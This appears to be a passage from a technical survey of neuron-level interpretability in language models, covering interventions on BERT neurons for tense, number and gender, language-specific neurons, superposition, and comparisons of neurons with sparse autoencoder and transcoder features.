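Antverg and Belinkov tested whether BERT uses the neurons that their three rankings select. They changed the top $k$ neurons of a word at layer 2, 7 or 12, ran the remaining layers and checked which word the model predicted. They did not hide any words, so the model's normal output is the word already in the sentence. They tested number and tense in English, Spanish and French, and gender in Spanish and French.

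Surprisingly, zeroing up to about 400 of the 768 neurons at layer 2, or 200 to 300 at the later layers, did not change the output in most cases. Once 600 to 700 were zeroed, the model mostly predicted meaningless punctuation. The three rankings gave similar results, and zeroing the lowest-ranked neurons first sometimes worked better than zeroing the highest-ranked first.

These results don't show that the neurons are unused. Repeating a visible word is easy, and a few hundred remaining neurons may be enough to identify it. Zero also isn't neutral for every neuron. If a neuron averages $-1$ on masculine words and $+1$ on feminine ones, setting it to zero removes the distinction, but if it averages 3 and 5, zero is an extreme masculine value.

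Antverg and Belinkov therefore tried shifting the neurons towards another label. To turn a word with label $z$ into one with label $z'$, they added to each selected neuron

$$\alpha_j \,\big(q_j(z') - q_j(z)\big),$$

where $q_j(z)$ is the neuron's average on words with label $z$. The coefficient $\alpha_j$ is 8 for the top-ranked neuron and falls to 0 for the lowest-ranked. They counted a change as successful if the predicted word had the same dictionary form and a different value of the property. For tense, "makes" turning into "made" is a success, but "make" or "prepared" is not.

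For Spanish gender at layer 2, shifting the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences changed 49% of the predictions. Successes made up 37% of all predictions, and unwanted changes made up the other 12%. Zeroing the same neurons changed 1% of the predictions and produced no successes.

The table shows the success rate at the point where shifting more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons in parentheses:

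| Property | Layer | Weight ranking | Gaussian ranking | Mean-difference ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| | 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (70) | 34% (30) |
| | 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 2 | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| | 7 | 26% (50) | 20% (40) | 25% (30) |
| | 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
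| | 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |
| | 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The mean-difference ranking usually did worse than the other two in probing, but here it mostly does better and needs fewer neurons. Antverg and Belinkov concluded that it tends to select neurons that the model uses. They also found that it caused more errors overall, which they attributed to neurons that the model also uses for other properties.

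The lead is less clear in other models. Each row below covers eight combinations of language and property at three layers, and counts how often each ranking had the highest success rate:

| Model | Mean difference | Weights | Gaussian | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 19 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| XLM-R | 11 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Three single-language models | 13 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

For English tense, the weight ranking beat the mean-difference ranking at every layer of every model. Success also varies greatly between properties. In multilingual BERT, the best success rate for English number was only 17%.

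### Does the size of the shift decide the result?

The design of this experiment may favor the mean-difference ranking. With two labels, the ranking sorts neurons by $|q_j(z') - q_j(z)|$, and the intervention moves each neuron by a multiple of this difference. The ranking therefore selects the neurons that the intervention will move furthest. It also gives the largest coefficients to the largest differences, so for any $k$, no other ranking produces a larger total shift.

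For small shifts, the effect on the model's preference between two words is approximately

$$\sum_j g_j\, \alpha_j\, \big(q_j(z') - q_j(z)\big),$$

where $g_j$ is how much the preference changes per unit of change in neuron $j$. Suppose the model were equally sensitive to every neuron and all the shifts pushed in the right direction. The mean-difference ranking would then win automatically, without having detected anything about use. Neuron B from the earlier example, which has no mean difference but a large probe weight because it cancels noise, would not move at all. A weight ranking that selects B wastes one of its $k$ places in this test, even if the model relies on B in the same way as the probe.

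The design is reasonable if "using" a neuron means relying on it to tell the labels apart, because a large mean difference is then part of use. Say neuron P has a mean difference of 2 and a sensitivity of 0.1, while neuron Q has a mean difference of 0.2 and a sensitivity of 0.5. The model responds five times as strongly to a unit of change in Q, but in ordinary text the difference between labels contributes $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$ through P and only $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ through Q.

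Antverg and Belinkov's other results suggest that shift size is only part of the explanation. The mean-difference ranking produced more errors, as larger shifts would be expected to. It had no clear advantage when they zeroed neurons, which shifts each neuron by an amount unrelated to its mean difference. But the weight ranking did better on English tense even though its total shift was no larger.

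A coefficient of 8 also moves activations far outside their normal range. A top-ranked neuron that averages $-1$ on masculine words and $+1$ on feminine ones would go from $-1$ to 15. Smaller coefficients produced few successes. The experiment therefore shows that these neurons can change the output at extreme values, which is weaker evidence about what they do at ordinary values.

Antverg and Belinkov take the Gaussian ranking's poor results as further evidence that the Gaussian probe succeeded by memorizing, but greedy selection's tendency to skip duplicates could also be responsible. If a model adds up a hundred copies of one gender neuron, a probe needs only one of them to predict gender, but an intervention has to change many of them to affect the output. A ranking that avoids duplicates would therefore work well for small probes and badly for interventions, even with no memorization.

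Later work has adopted the conclusion more than the concern about shift size. *IDANI* (2022), which changes neurons to adapt a model to new kinds of text, cites the result as showing that mean differences work better for interventions. Sajjad and colleagues endorse the broader recommendation to test a ranking with a method other than the one that produced it. The shift doesn't meet that standard, because it is too similar to the mean-difference ranking to be a neutral test. A fairer comparison would give every ranking the same total shift.

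*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* ran a control of this kind for a different property, the language of a text. The intervention replaces the selected neurons' activations with their average over the other languages, so here too, the selected neurons tend to be ones whose activations will change a lot. The control changed the activations of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the selected neurons raised the average loss on the target language by 1.198, and changing the random ones raised it by 0.013.

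Shift size therefore explains very little of that result. The shifts were matched in standard deviations, though, so a control neuron with a narrow range may still have moved less in absolute terms. The control also doesn't establish what happened in BERT, where the coefficients were much larger.

### Language-specific neurons

Much of the recent intervention work concerns neurons for whole languages, a broader property than tense. But these experiments measure the damage to everything else the model does, which earlier work often left out.

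*CRANE* (2026) builds that measurement into its definition. A set of neurons is specific to a language only if changing it harms that language disproportionately. This is stricter than selecting neurons that are active mostly in one language, as the entropy ranking described earlier does. Depending on the test, neurons from the entropy ranking have weak or substantial effects. The distribution-aware study compared them with its own selection in Llama-3.1-8B, using the increase in loss on Wikipedia text:

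| Neurons selected by | Number | Target language | Other languages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy ranking only | 3,598 | 0.103 | 0.021 | 5 |
| Both | 989 | 0.265 | 0.001 | 203 |
| Distribution-aware ranking only | 1,983 | 0.295 | 0.004 | 75 |

The neurons that both methods selected were the most specific. This somewhat supports the idea that agreement between rankings is informative, although the neurons that only the newer method selected did slightly more damage to the target language.

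Specificity also depends on how many neurons one selects. As a looser threshold admitted more neurons in the study, the ratio of target damage to other damage fell steadily for both models and both test sets. The ratio is therefore hard to interpret without a neuron count.

The direction of the intervention also matters. Using the 61 English neurons from the entropy ranking, the researchers could switch output into English 97% of the time, but out of English only 1% of the time. Using English neurons with negative average activations on English text, they could switch output out of English 75% of the time. The entropy ranking misses many of these neurons because it counts only positive activations as active. Someone who tested only one direction would draw the wrong conclusion about one of the two groups.

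*Language Arithmetics* measured how success in changing a model's output language depends on the number of neurons. It asked Llama-3.1-8B simple questions in 21 languages and tried to make the model answer in a different language. The intervention switched off the neurons for the question's language. It then took the average activations of the target language's neurons for that language, and either added them to the neurons' current values or replaced those values with them.

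| Share of neurons selected | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 42% | 48% | 52% | 55% | 55% |
| Replacing | 36% | 39% | 43% | 43% | 43% |

Both curves flatten, but at different heights, so the curve describes the intervention as well as the neurons.

*Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) compared languages with academic subjects in three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. A linear probe identified the subject of a question, such as biomedicine or the humanities, with over 85% accuracy, but none of 939,008 feed-forward neurons had more than 60% of its activity in a single subject. About 1% of neurons passed that threshold for English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

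They then zeroed the 2% of neurons most selective for each category and subtracted the effect of zeroing random neurons. For languages and code, the damage fell almost entirely on the matching category. For subjects, they call the damage flat, although zeroing the neurons chosen for a subject hurt that subject up to 2.4 times as much as it hurt the others. So a subject can be easy to decode without having neurons of its own. The model may still use information about the subject through neurons that also serve other subjects.

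The damage levels off quickly as more neurons are zeroed. For Chinese in Mistral-7B, zeroing 0.5% of the neurons (2,293) raised the loss by 6.09, zeroing 2% raised it by 8.58, and zeroing 5% raised it by 9.03. The first 0.5% therefore accounted for about two thirds of the increase at 5%.

Whether a set of neurons looks specific also depends on which side effects one measures. Zeroing the code neurons lowered accuracy on English math word problems by 16 to 24 points more than zeroing random neurons did. In Llama-3.2-3B, the neurons for one category had almost no average effect on how well the model predicted text in the others, yet zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered accuracy on the same problems by 10 points. These accuracies are noisy (zeroing random neurons in the smallest model raised its score from 31% to 36%), but Armstrong and colleagues found the effect of the code neurons in all three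 models.

### How many neurons it takes to change grammar

Zeroing one neuron at a time worked well for the LSTM, but it can miss neurons that share a function. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six feed-forward neurons that help a model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them has almost no effect, but removing several disrupts the prediction. Removing six random neurons has little effect.

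In the reverse test, the researchers removed every feed-forward neuron in the same six layers except these six and four that are always active. Those ten neurons, out of 86,016, were enough to preserve most predictions. For this narrow behavior, the six neurons pass tests of both sufficiency and necessity inside the model, which a probe cannot establish.

Results are weaker for broader grammatical abilities. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) examined 67 grammatical phenomena from the BLiMP benchmark in seven models. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1% of hidden-state coordinates that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, then zeroed them and tested the model on new sentence pairs. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points when they zeroed random coordinates. The average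 drop for individual models ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek-LLM-7B to 20.9 in Gemma-3-4B.

The selection was quite stable, with two halves of the data producing sets that shared between 63% and 95% of their units. But when Kryvosheieva and colleagues zeroed the units, phenomena with more stable sets did not show significantly larger drops. A ranking that consistently picks the same neurons therefore doesn't necessarily pick the ones that matter most to the model.

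*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports a larger effect. It disabled 5,228 feed-forward neurons associated with parts of speech, 1.1% of the total, and the next predicted word changed its part of speech 41.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% for random neurons. This measure counts every change of part of speech, even when the new word makes no sense. It is closer to Antverg and Belinkov's overall error count than to their count of successes, so some of the effect could be general damage to the model.

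Random baselines matter here because most neurons affect the output at least slightly. In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) changed randomly chosen feed-forward neurons in seven models and measured the probability of the correct answer to factual questions. In six of the models, over 90% of the neurons had a nearly linear effect when changed slightly. When Zhao and colleagues changed many random neurons at once, each in the direction that raised this probability, the effects added up, though they became less predictable as the number of neurons grew. Whether a model "uses" a neuron is therefore a matter of degree, and changing a large enough set will change the output even if the set wasn't selected for the property.

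A very small set of neurons can have a large effect if the neurons are chosen jointly. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons, defined as coordinates of attention-head outputs, that would make a model perform a task without instructions or examples, such as translating a word into French. Across 12 tasks and three models, shifting 64 neurons raised average accuracy from at most 28% to between 86% and 98%. Often 4 to 32 were enough. Choosing the 64 neurons with the largest individually estimated effects gave only 53% to 74%, because the neurons interact.

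Such an intervention shows that a few neurons are sufficient to trigger a behavior, but not that the model normally relies on them, since the method also optimizes how far to push each one. The neurons also aren't exclusive to one concept. When Ernst and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B towards 150 concepts, including grammatical patterns, with 256 neurons per concept, 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the sets.

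## How model size and the choice of unit change the answer

A hidden vector is a point in space, and its neurons are the point's coordinates along a particular set of axes. The same point can be described using other axes, and a property encoded in one coordinate on one set of axes could be spread over hundreds on another. The meaning of a neuron count therefore depends on whether the model's computation favors the axes the researcher used.

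### The same feature on two sets of axes

Suppose a vector has four neurons, and the averages for past and present verbs lie 3 apart along the direction $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. Each neuron's averages then differ by 1.5. Each neuron also has independent, normally distributed noise with variance 1. Now rotate the axes with

$$R = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

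The first new neuron is half the sum of the four old ones. The rotation turns $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ into $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, so the averages differ by 3 on the first new neuron and by nothing on the other three. The noise stays independent with variance 1. The best possible accuracies are:

| Neurons | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original axes | 77.3% | 85.6% | 90.3% | 93.3% |
| Rotated axes | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

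An unpenalized linear probe on all four neurons performs the same before and after the rotation, because $(Rw) \cdot (Rh) = w \cdot h$, so every set of weights has an exact equivalent on the new axes. Adding an L2 penalty doesn't change this, since rotation preserves the sum of squares. Adding an L1 penalty does, because the best weights are $(1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5)$ before the rotation and $(3, 0, 0, 0)$ after it, so the penalty on the same probe is twice as large on the original axes.

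The effect is larger in a vector the size of BERT's. A randomly chosen direction has a small component on nearly all of the 768 neurons. With the same distance between the averages and the same noise, the best single neuron would reach only about 57% accuracy, and it would take about 260 neurons to come within 2 points of full accuracy. The top-k curve would make the property look widely distributed, although the model represents it along a single direction.

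### Which axes the model fixes

Leaving out normalization, a transformer's feed-forward block computes

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + W_{\text{out}}\, \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}},$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. The hidden vector $h$ meets only matrices and additions. If one rotated every hidden vector in the model and adjusted the matrices to match, the model would make exactly the same predictions with completely different hidden-state neurons.

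Rotating the axes does change the computation for the feed-forward units, which are the outputs of $\sigma$. For example, the nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate $(1, -1)$ by 45 degrees, we get $(1.41, 0)$, which the nonlinearity leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. Researchers therefore say that the feed-forward units have a *privileged basis*. Gurnee and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for these units, and they see no reason to expect a feature to line up with a few hidden-state coordinates.

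The symmetry of hidden states is imperfect in practice. Normalization layers rescale each coordinate separately, dropout switches off individual coordinates rather than directions, and some coordinates of BERT take unusually large values. A small count of hidden-state coordinates, such as the two neurons for English tense in multilingual BERT or the ten or so for grammaticality in current models, therefore suggests that training favored those axes. A large count, such as BERT's 1,500 neurons for CCG supertagging, could reflect either many separate pieces of information or a smaller number of directions that don't line up with the axes. The single units for sentiment and for subject number come from recurrent networks, whose gates act on each coordinate separately, so those coordinates were fixed in the same way as feed-forward units.

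To test whether the axes defined by feed-forward neurons matter, Gurnee and colleagues searched the early layers of Pythia-1B for neurons that recognize compound words such as "social security". They then repeated the search on five sets of random combinations of neurons. The best 50 neurons predicted the compound words better than the best 50 combinations. The researchers think the test understates the difference, because it only required distinguishing "social security" from word pairs that share one of its words.

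### More features than neurons

In the four-neuron example, a rotation gave the feature a neuron of its own. With superposition, no rotation can do this for every feature, because the model represents more features than it has neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by the directions of the features, not by how neurons behave. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, yet there is no superposition. So a neuron that responds to both tense and number is not by itself evidence of superposition.

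Gurnee and colleagues give a construction that fits any number of features into two dimensions, provided only one occurs at a time. For five features, five arrows of length 1.20 are spaced evenly around a circle, and each feature sets the vector to its own arrow. A feature's reading is the dot product of the vector with that feature's arrow, minus 0.447, with any negative result replaced by zero. If only feature 1 is present, its reading is $1.447 - 0.447 = 1$. Its two neighbors read $0.447 - 0.447 = 0$, and the other two come out negative and become zero, so all five readings are exactly right.

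The scheme fails when features occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both present, both read zero, while feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, reads 0.447. Superposition therefore suits features that exclude each other. The current word may complete "social security" or "prime factors", but not both. Parts of speech also exclude each other, but a verb has both a tense and a number, so tense and number would interfere more if they shared neurons this way.

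Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 compound words and found many individual neurons that separated a compound almost perfectly from word pairs sharing one of its words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. For "social security", they show three such neurons from one layer. Each also activates on other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but few phrases activate all three, so the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed. By the test of sufficiency, the compound is localized in these three neurons, even though none of them responds only to it.

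A top-k curve can also rise because the feature is a union of narrower ones. A probe for "athlete" might do badly with one neuron and well with five because the model has separate neurons for five sports. Gurnee and colleagues point out that checking which neurons activate together can reveal this case, since each athlete would activate only one of them. A feature can also be an intersection. A model with separate neurons for "living", "female" and "soccer player" needs all three to identify a living female soccer player, and joint activation doesn't distinguish this from superposition.

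Grammatical labels raise the same problem. In Pythia-6.9B, one neuron found by probing for passive verbs activates on all of them, but also on neighboring prepositions and some other past participles. A neuron found by probing for verbs in general activates on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. Neither neuron fits its label well, although each activates in a fairly clear pattern. If a model divides verbs into groups that differ from the annotators' categories, a probe for "verb" will need several neurons even if each group has its own dedicated neuron.

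### Seven Pythia models

The Pythia models are suited to studying scale because they were trained on the same data in the same order. Gurnee and colleagues probed seven of them, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for over 100 features. Many were linguistic: 16 parts of speech, 29 grammatical relations such as subject and object, and 22 features of word form such as tense and number. The others included programming languages, LaTeX markup and facts about people. Each probe used the feed-forward neurons of a single layer.

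The early layers showed the most sharing. The evidence came from the compound-word neurons and, indirectly, from the weights. In the circle construction, packing in more features requires longer arrows and a larger subtraction. Five features need a length of 1.20 and a subtraction of 0.447, while ten need 2.29 and 4.24. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the same pattern, large input weights together with strongly negative constants, and found it mainly in the first quarter of the layers. They caution that the construction describes hidden states and that other causes could produce the pattern.

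Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to one kind of text, such as French, code in the Go language, or patent documents. These are broader properties than tense. Setting a French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest. The smallest model has 12,288 feed-forward neurons and the largest has 524,288, so a single neuron is a much smaller part of the largest model. Gurnee and colleagues call these neurons "seemingly" monosemantic (responding to one feature) because ruling out responses to very rare features would require searching an enormous amount of text.

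One study of scale used adaptive thresholding to go from 256 neurons to one and recorded the F1 score in the best layer. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons for the same score, because of gains on features such as programming languages and facts about people. Parts of speech and compound words changed surprisingly little with size. For some of the simplest features of the text itself, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons.

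Model size may have two opposing effects on how localized a property is. Larger models learn rarer features, some of which get their own neurons, while even the smallest model has learned parts of speech. But larger models can split a feature across several neurons. Where a small model has one neuron for words in capitals, a large one may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A probe for capitals then needs all of them.

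The result for parts of speech is stable across model sizes when measured as a number of neurons, but not as a percentage of the layer. Eight neurons are 0.39% of a layer in the smallest model and 0.05% in the largest, so by percentage, parts of speech became about eight times as localized. The design also favors larger models, because picking the best of 32 layers gives more chances of a high score than picking the best of 6. This makes the improvement for other features slightly less convincing, but it strengthens the evidence that parts of speech did not improve.

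Prefixes and suffixes were an exception. They were not sparsely represented, although a probe on all the neurons identified them fairly accurately. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that feed-forward neurons don't need to compute such a feature because the word piece's input vector already contains it.

The number of neurons selected affected these probes more than the method of selecting them. Going from one neuron to eight raised the best average F1 score by 0.074, while the best and worst methods, excluding random selection, were 0.014 apart with one neuron and 0.020 apart with eight. The F-statistic, which divides the variation between labels by the variation within them, gave average F1 scores within 0.001 of the mean-difference ranking's at every size from one to eight neurons. It doesn't depend on a neuron's scale, so scale apparently mattered little for these feed-forward units, though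 the preliminary filter by mean difference could have hidden its effect. Ranking by mutual information gave an average F1 of 0.831 with one neuron and 0.886 with eight. These averages mix grammar with code and facts, so they don't establish which method is best for grammar alone.

### Features learned by sparse autoencoders

If a model's features don't line up with its neurons, one can try to learn better axes. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a much longer vector $f$, in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs $h$ from it:

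$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ to bring $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping few entries of $f$ active. Each entry of $f$ is a learned feature whose direction is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. $f$ can have far more entries than there are neurons, so in principle features that share neurons can each get their own entry.

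Sparse probing works on these features as it does on neurons. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes two common versions of the test, one with five tasks and one with 113. Most of the tasks test for properties other than grammar, such as whether a text is in French or whether a person is a doctor.

The comparison again depends on the number of features, $k$. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, compared them with principal component analysis, which only rotates the axes to the directions in which activations vary most. The learned features' advantage grew substantially as $k$ rose from 1 to 5. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes on learned features with ordinary probes across more than 100 datasets and found that the learned features gave no improvement. But ordinary probes may use the whole vector, so that result concerns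 accuracy more than localization.

For localization, the better comparison is between equal numbers of neurons and learned features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, made it on the 113 tasks. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. In the models they tested, a feed-forward neuron is the product of two signals and can take large positive or negative values, so they counted each neuron as two units, one for each sign. These are some of the average AUC scores:

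| Model | Neurons, 1 unit | Transcoder, 1 unit | Neurons, 16 units | Transcoder, 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.919 | 0.907 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.872 | 0.802 | 0.913 | 0.882 |

Neurons did at least as well in every model and at every size tested, but their lead shrank as more units became available. In the paper's second set of one-unit scores, neurons are still ahead everywhere, but by only 0.011 in Llama 3.1 8B.

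Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 word pairs in the first six layers of several models. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, one neuron averaged an AUC of 0.891 and one transcoder feature averaged 0.988. With eight units, the averages were 0.991 for neurons and 0.996 for transcoder features. Transcoder features therefore seem to localize word pairs much better than neurons when the comparison uses one unit, but the difference almost disappears with eight.

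They also checked whether the best single unit represented the word pair. The text that most activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the pair in 75.6% of cases, compared with 0.0% for neurons. This fits the earlier finding in Pythia that early neurons represent compound words jointly. It also means that a high probe score doesn't show that a unit represents the property. The match rate also depends on how the transcoder was trained. In Qwen 3 4B, two transcoders had similar AUCs, but the chosen features matched the word pair 21.7% of the time in one and 2.6% in the other.

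In later layers, many of the learned features were near-copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if its input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, neuron features made up 5.9% of the transcoder's features but 57.9% of all feature activations. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the shares were 37.1% and 82.8%. The share of features rose partly because the larger model has more neurons to copy, while the transcoder stayed the same size. In early layers, neuron features accounted for few activations.

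They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In the smallest pair, about 9,800 features appeared in both transcoders, about 7,600 of them neuron features. In the largest pair, with a million features each, 22,000 appeared in both, about half of them neuron features. Other features were more likely to depend on the random start, which makes them less reliable units to count. This supports the view that the neuron axes are meaningful in later layers, though a transcoder imitates a block built from those neurons, which makes it more likely to recover them.

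Learned features can also correspond to whole languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found features, mainly in middle to late layers, that are active mostly in one language, and identified the language of a text by counting them. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that feed-forward neurons are nearly as interpretable as learned features, which suggests that learning new features may add less than researchers had expected.

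### Subject–verb agreement in the neuron basis

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared units by intervention instead of probing. They tested whether Llama 3.1 8B gives a verb the same number as its subject. The sentences had four forms, some with another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each kind of unit, they scored every unit's effect on the model's preference for the correct verb form, kept the top $k$ units as a *circuit*, and set all the others to their average activations.

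Write $m$ for the preference, which is the correct form's score minus the incorrect form's. The *faithfulness* of a circuit $C$ is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average. A value of 1 means that the circuit is sufficient for the model's usual preference. They also did the reverse, setting the circuit to its averages and keeping everything else. If the same fraction then falls to 0, the circuit is necessary as well.

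Arora and colleagues compared two units from the same feed-forward block, which is close to a real-world version of the rotation example. One unit is the activation just after the nonlinearity, and the other is a coordinate of the block's output, which is a linear function of those activations. Circuits made of output coordinates had to be about 100 times as large to work equally well, even though a block in this model has 14,336 activations and only 4,096 output coordinates. The researchers attribute the difference to the privileged basis. Experiments on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters gave a similar result.

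Whether neurons were as sparse as sparse autoencoder features depended on the method used to rank the units. The first method, integrated gradients, multiplies the change in a unit's activation between the singular and plural sentences by the average sensitivity of the model's preference to that unit, measured at several points between the two activations. With this ranking, circuits of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits of features. The second method, RelP, calculates the sensitivity once, with the model's nonlinear parts held fixed. With RelP, about 200 neurons were almost perfectly sufficient and necessary, and the size difference disappeared. A researcher who used only integrated gradients would have concluded that grammatical number is more localized in features than in neurons.

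The figure of 200 counts a neuron twice if it appears at two word positions, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller. It is still far more than the two units found for subject number in the older recurrent network, but that earlier count included only units whose individual removal did serious damage, whereas the circuit has to reproduce nearly the whole preference.

Many neurons in the circuit respond to grammatical number, but not always in a simple way. One in layer 17 activates on plural nouns in several languages. Another, in layer 19, is negative on plural subjects in English and positive on what appear to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese, so it is easier to interpret if its negative and positive activations are treated as two separate units. The important neurons at the subject are mostly in middle layers and represent the noun's number, while those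 just before the verb are in very late layers and represent the upcoming verb's number.

The choice of unit also changed where agreement seemed to happen. The highest-scoring activations were spread fairly evenly through the layers, while the highest-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two. Being distributed across layers is different from being distributed across many neurons. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, use "distributed" in a third sense. They found that about 1% of the feed-forward neurons in the last layer of Pythia and GPT-2 models have an outsized influence on predictions of rare words, which concerns word frequency rather than grammar. That influence is localized by neuron count, but they call it distributed because the neurons don't form separate clusters and the model has no special pathway leading to them.
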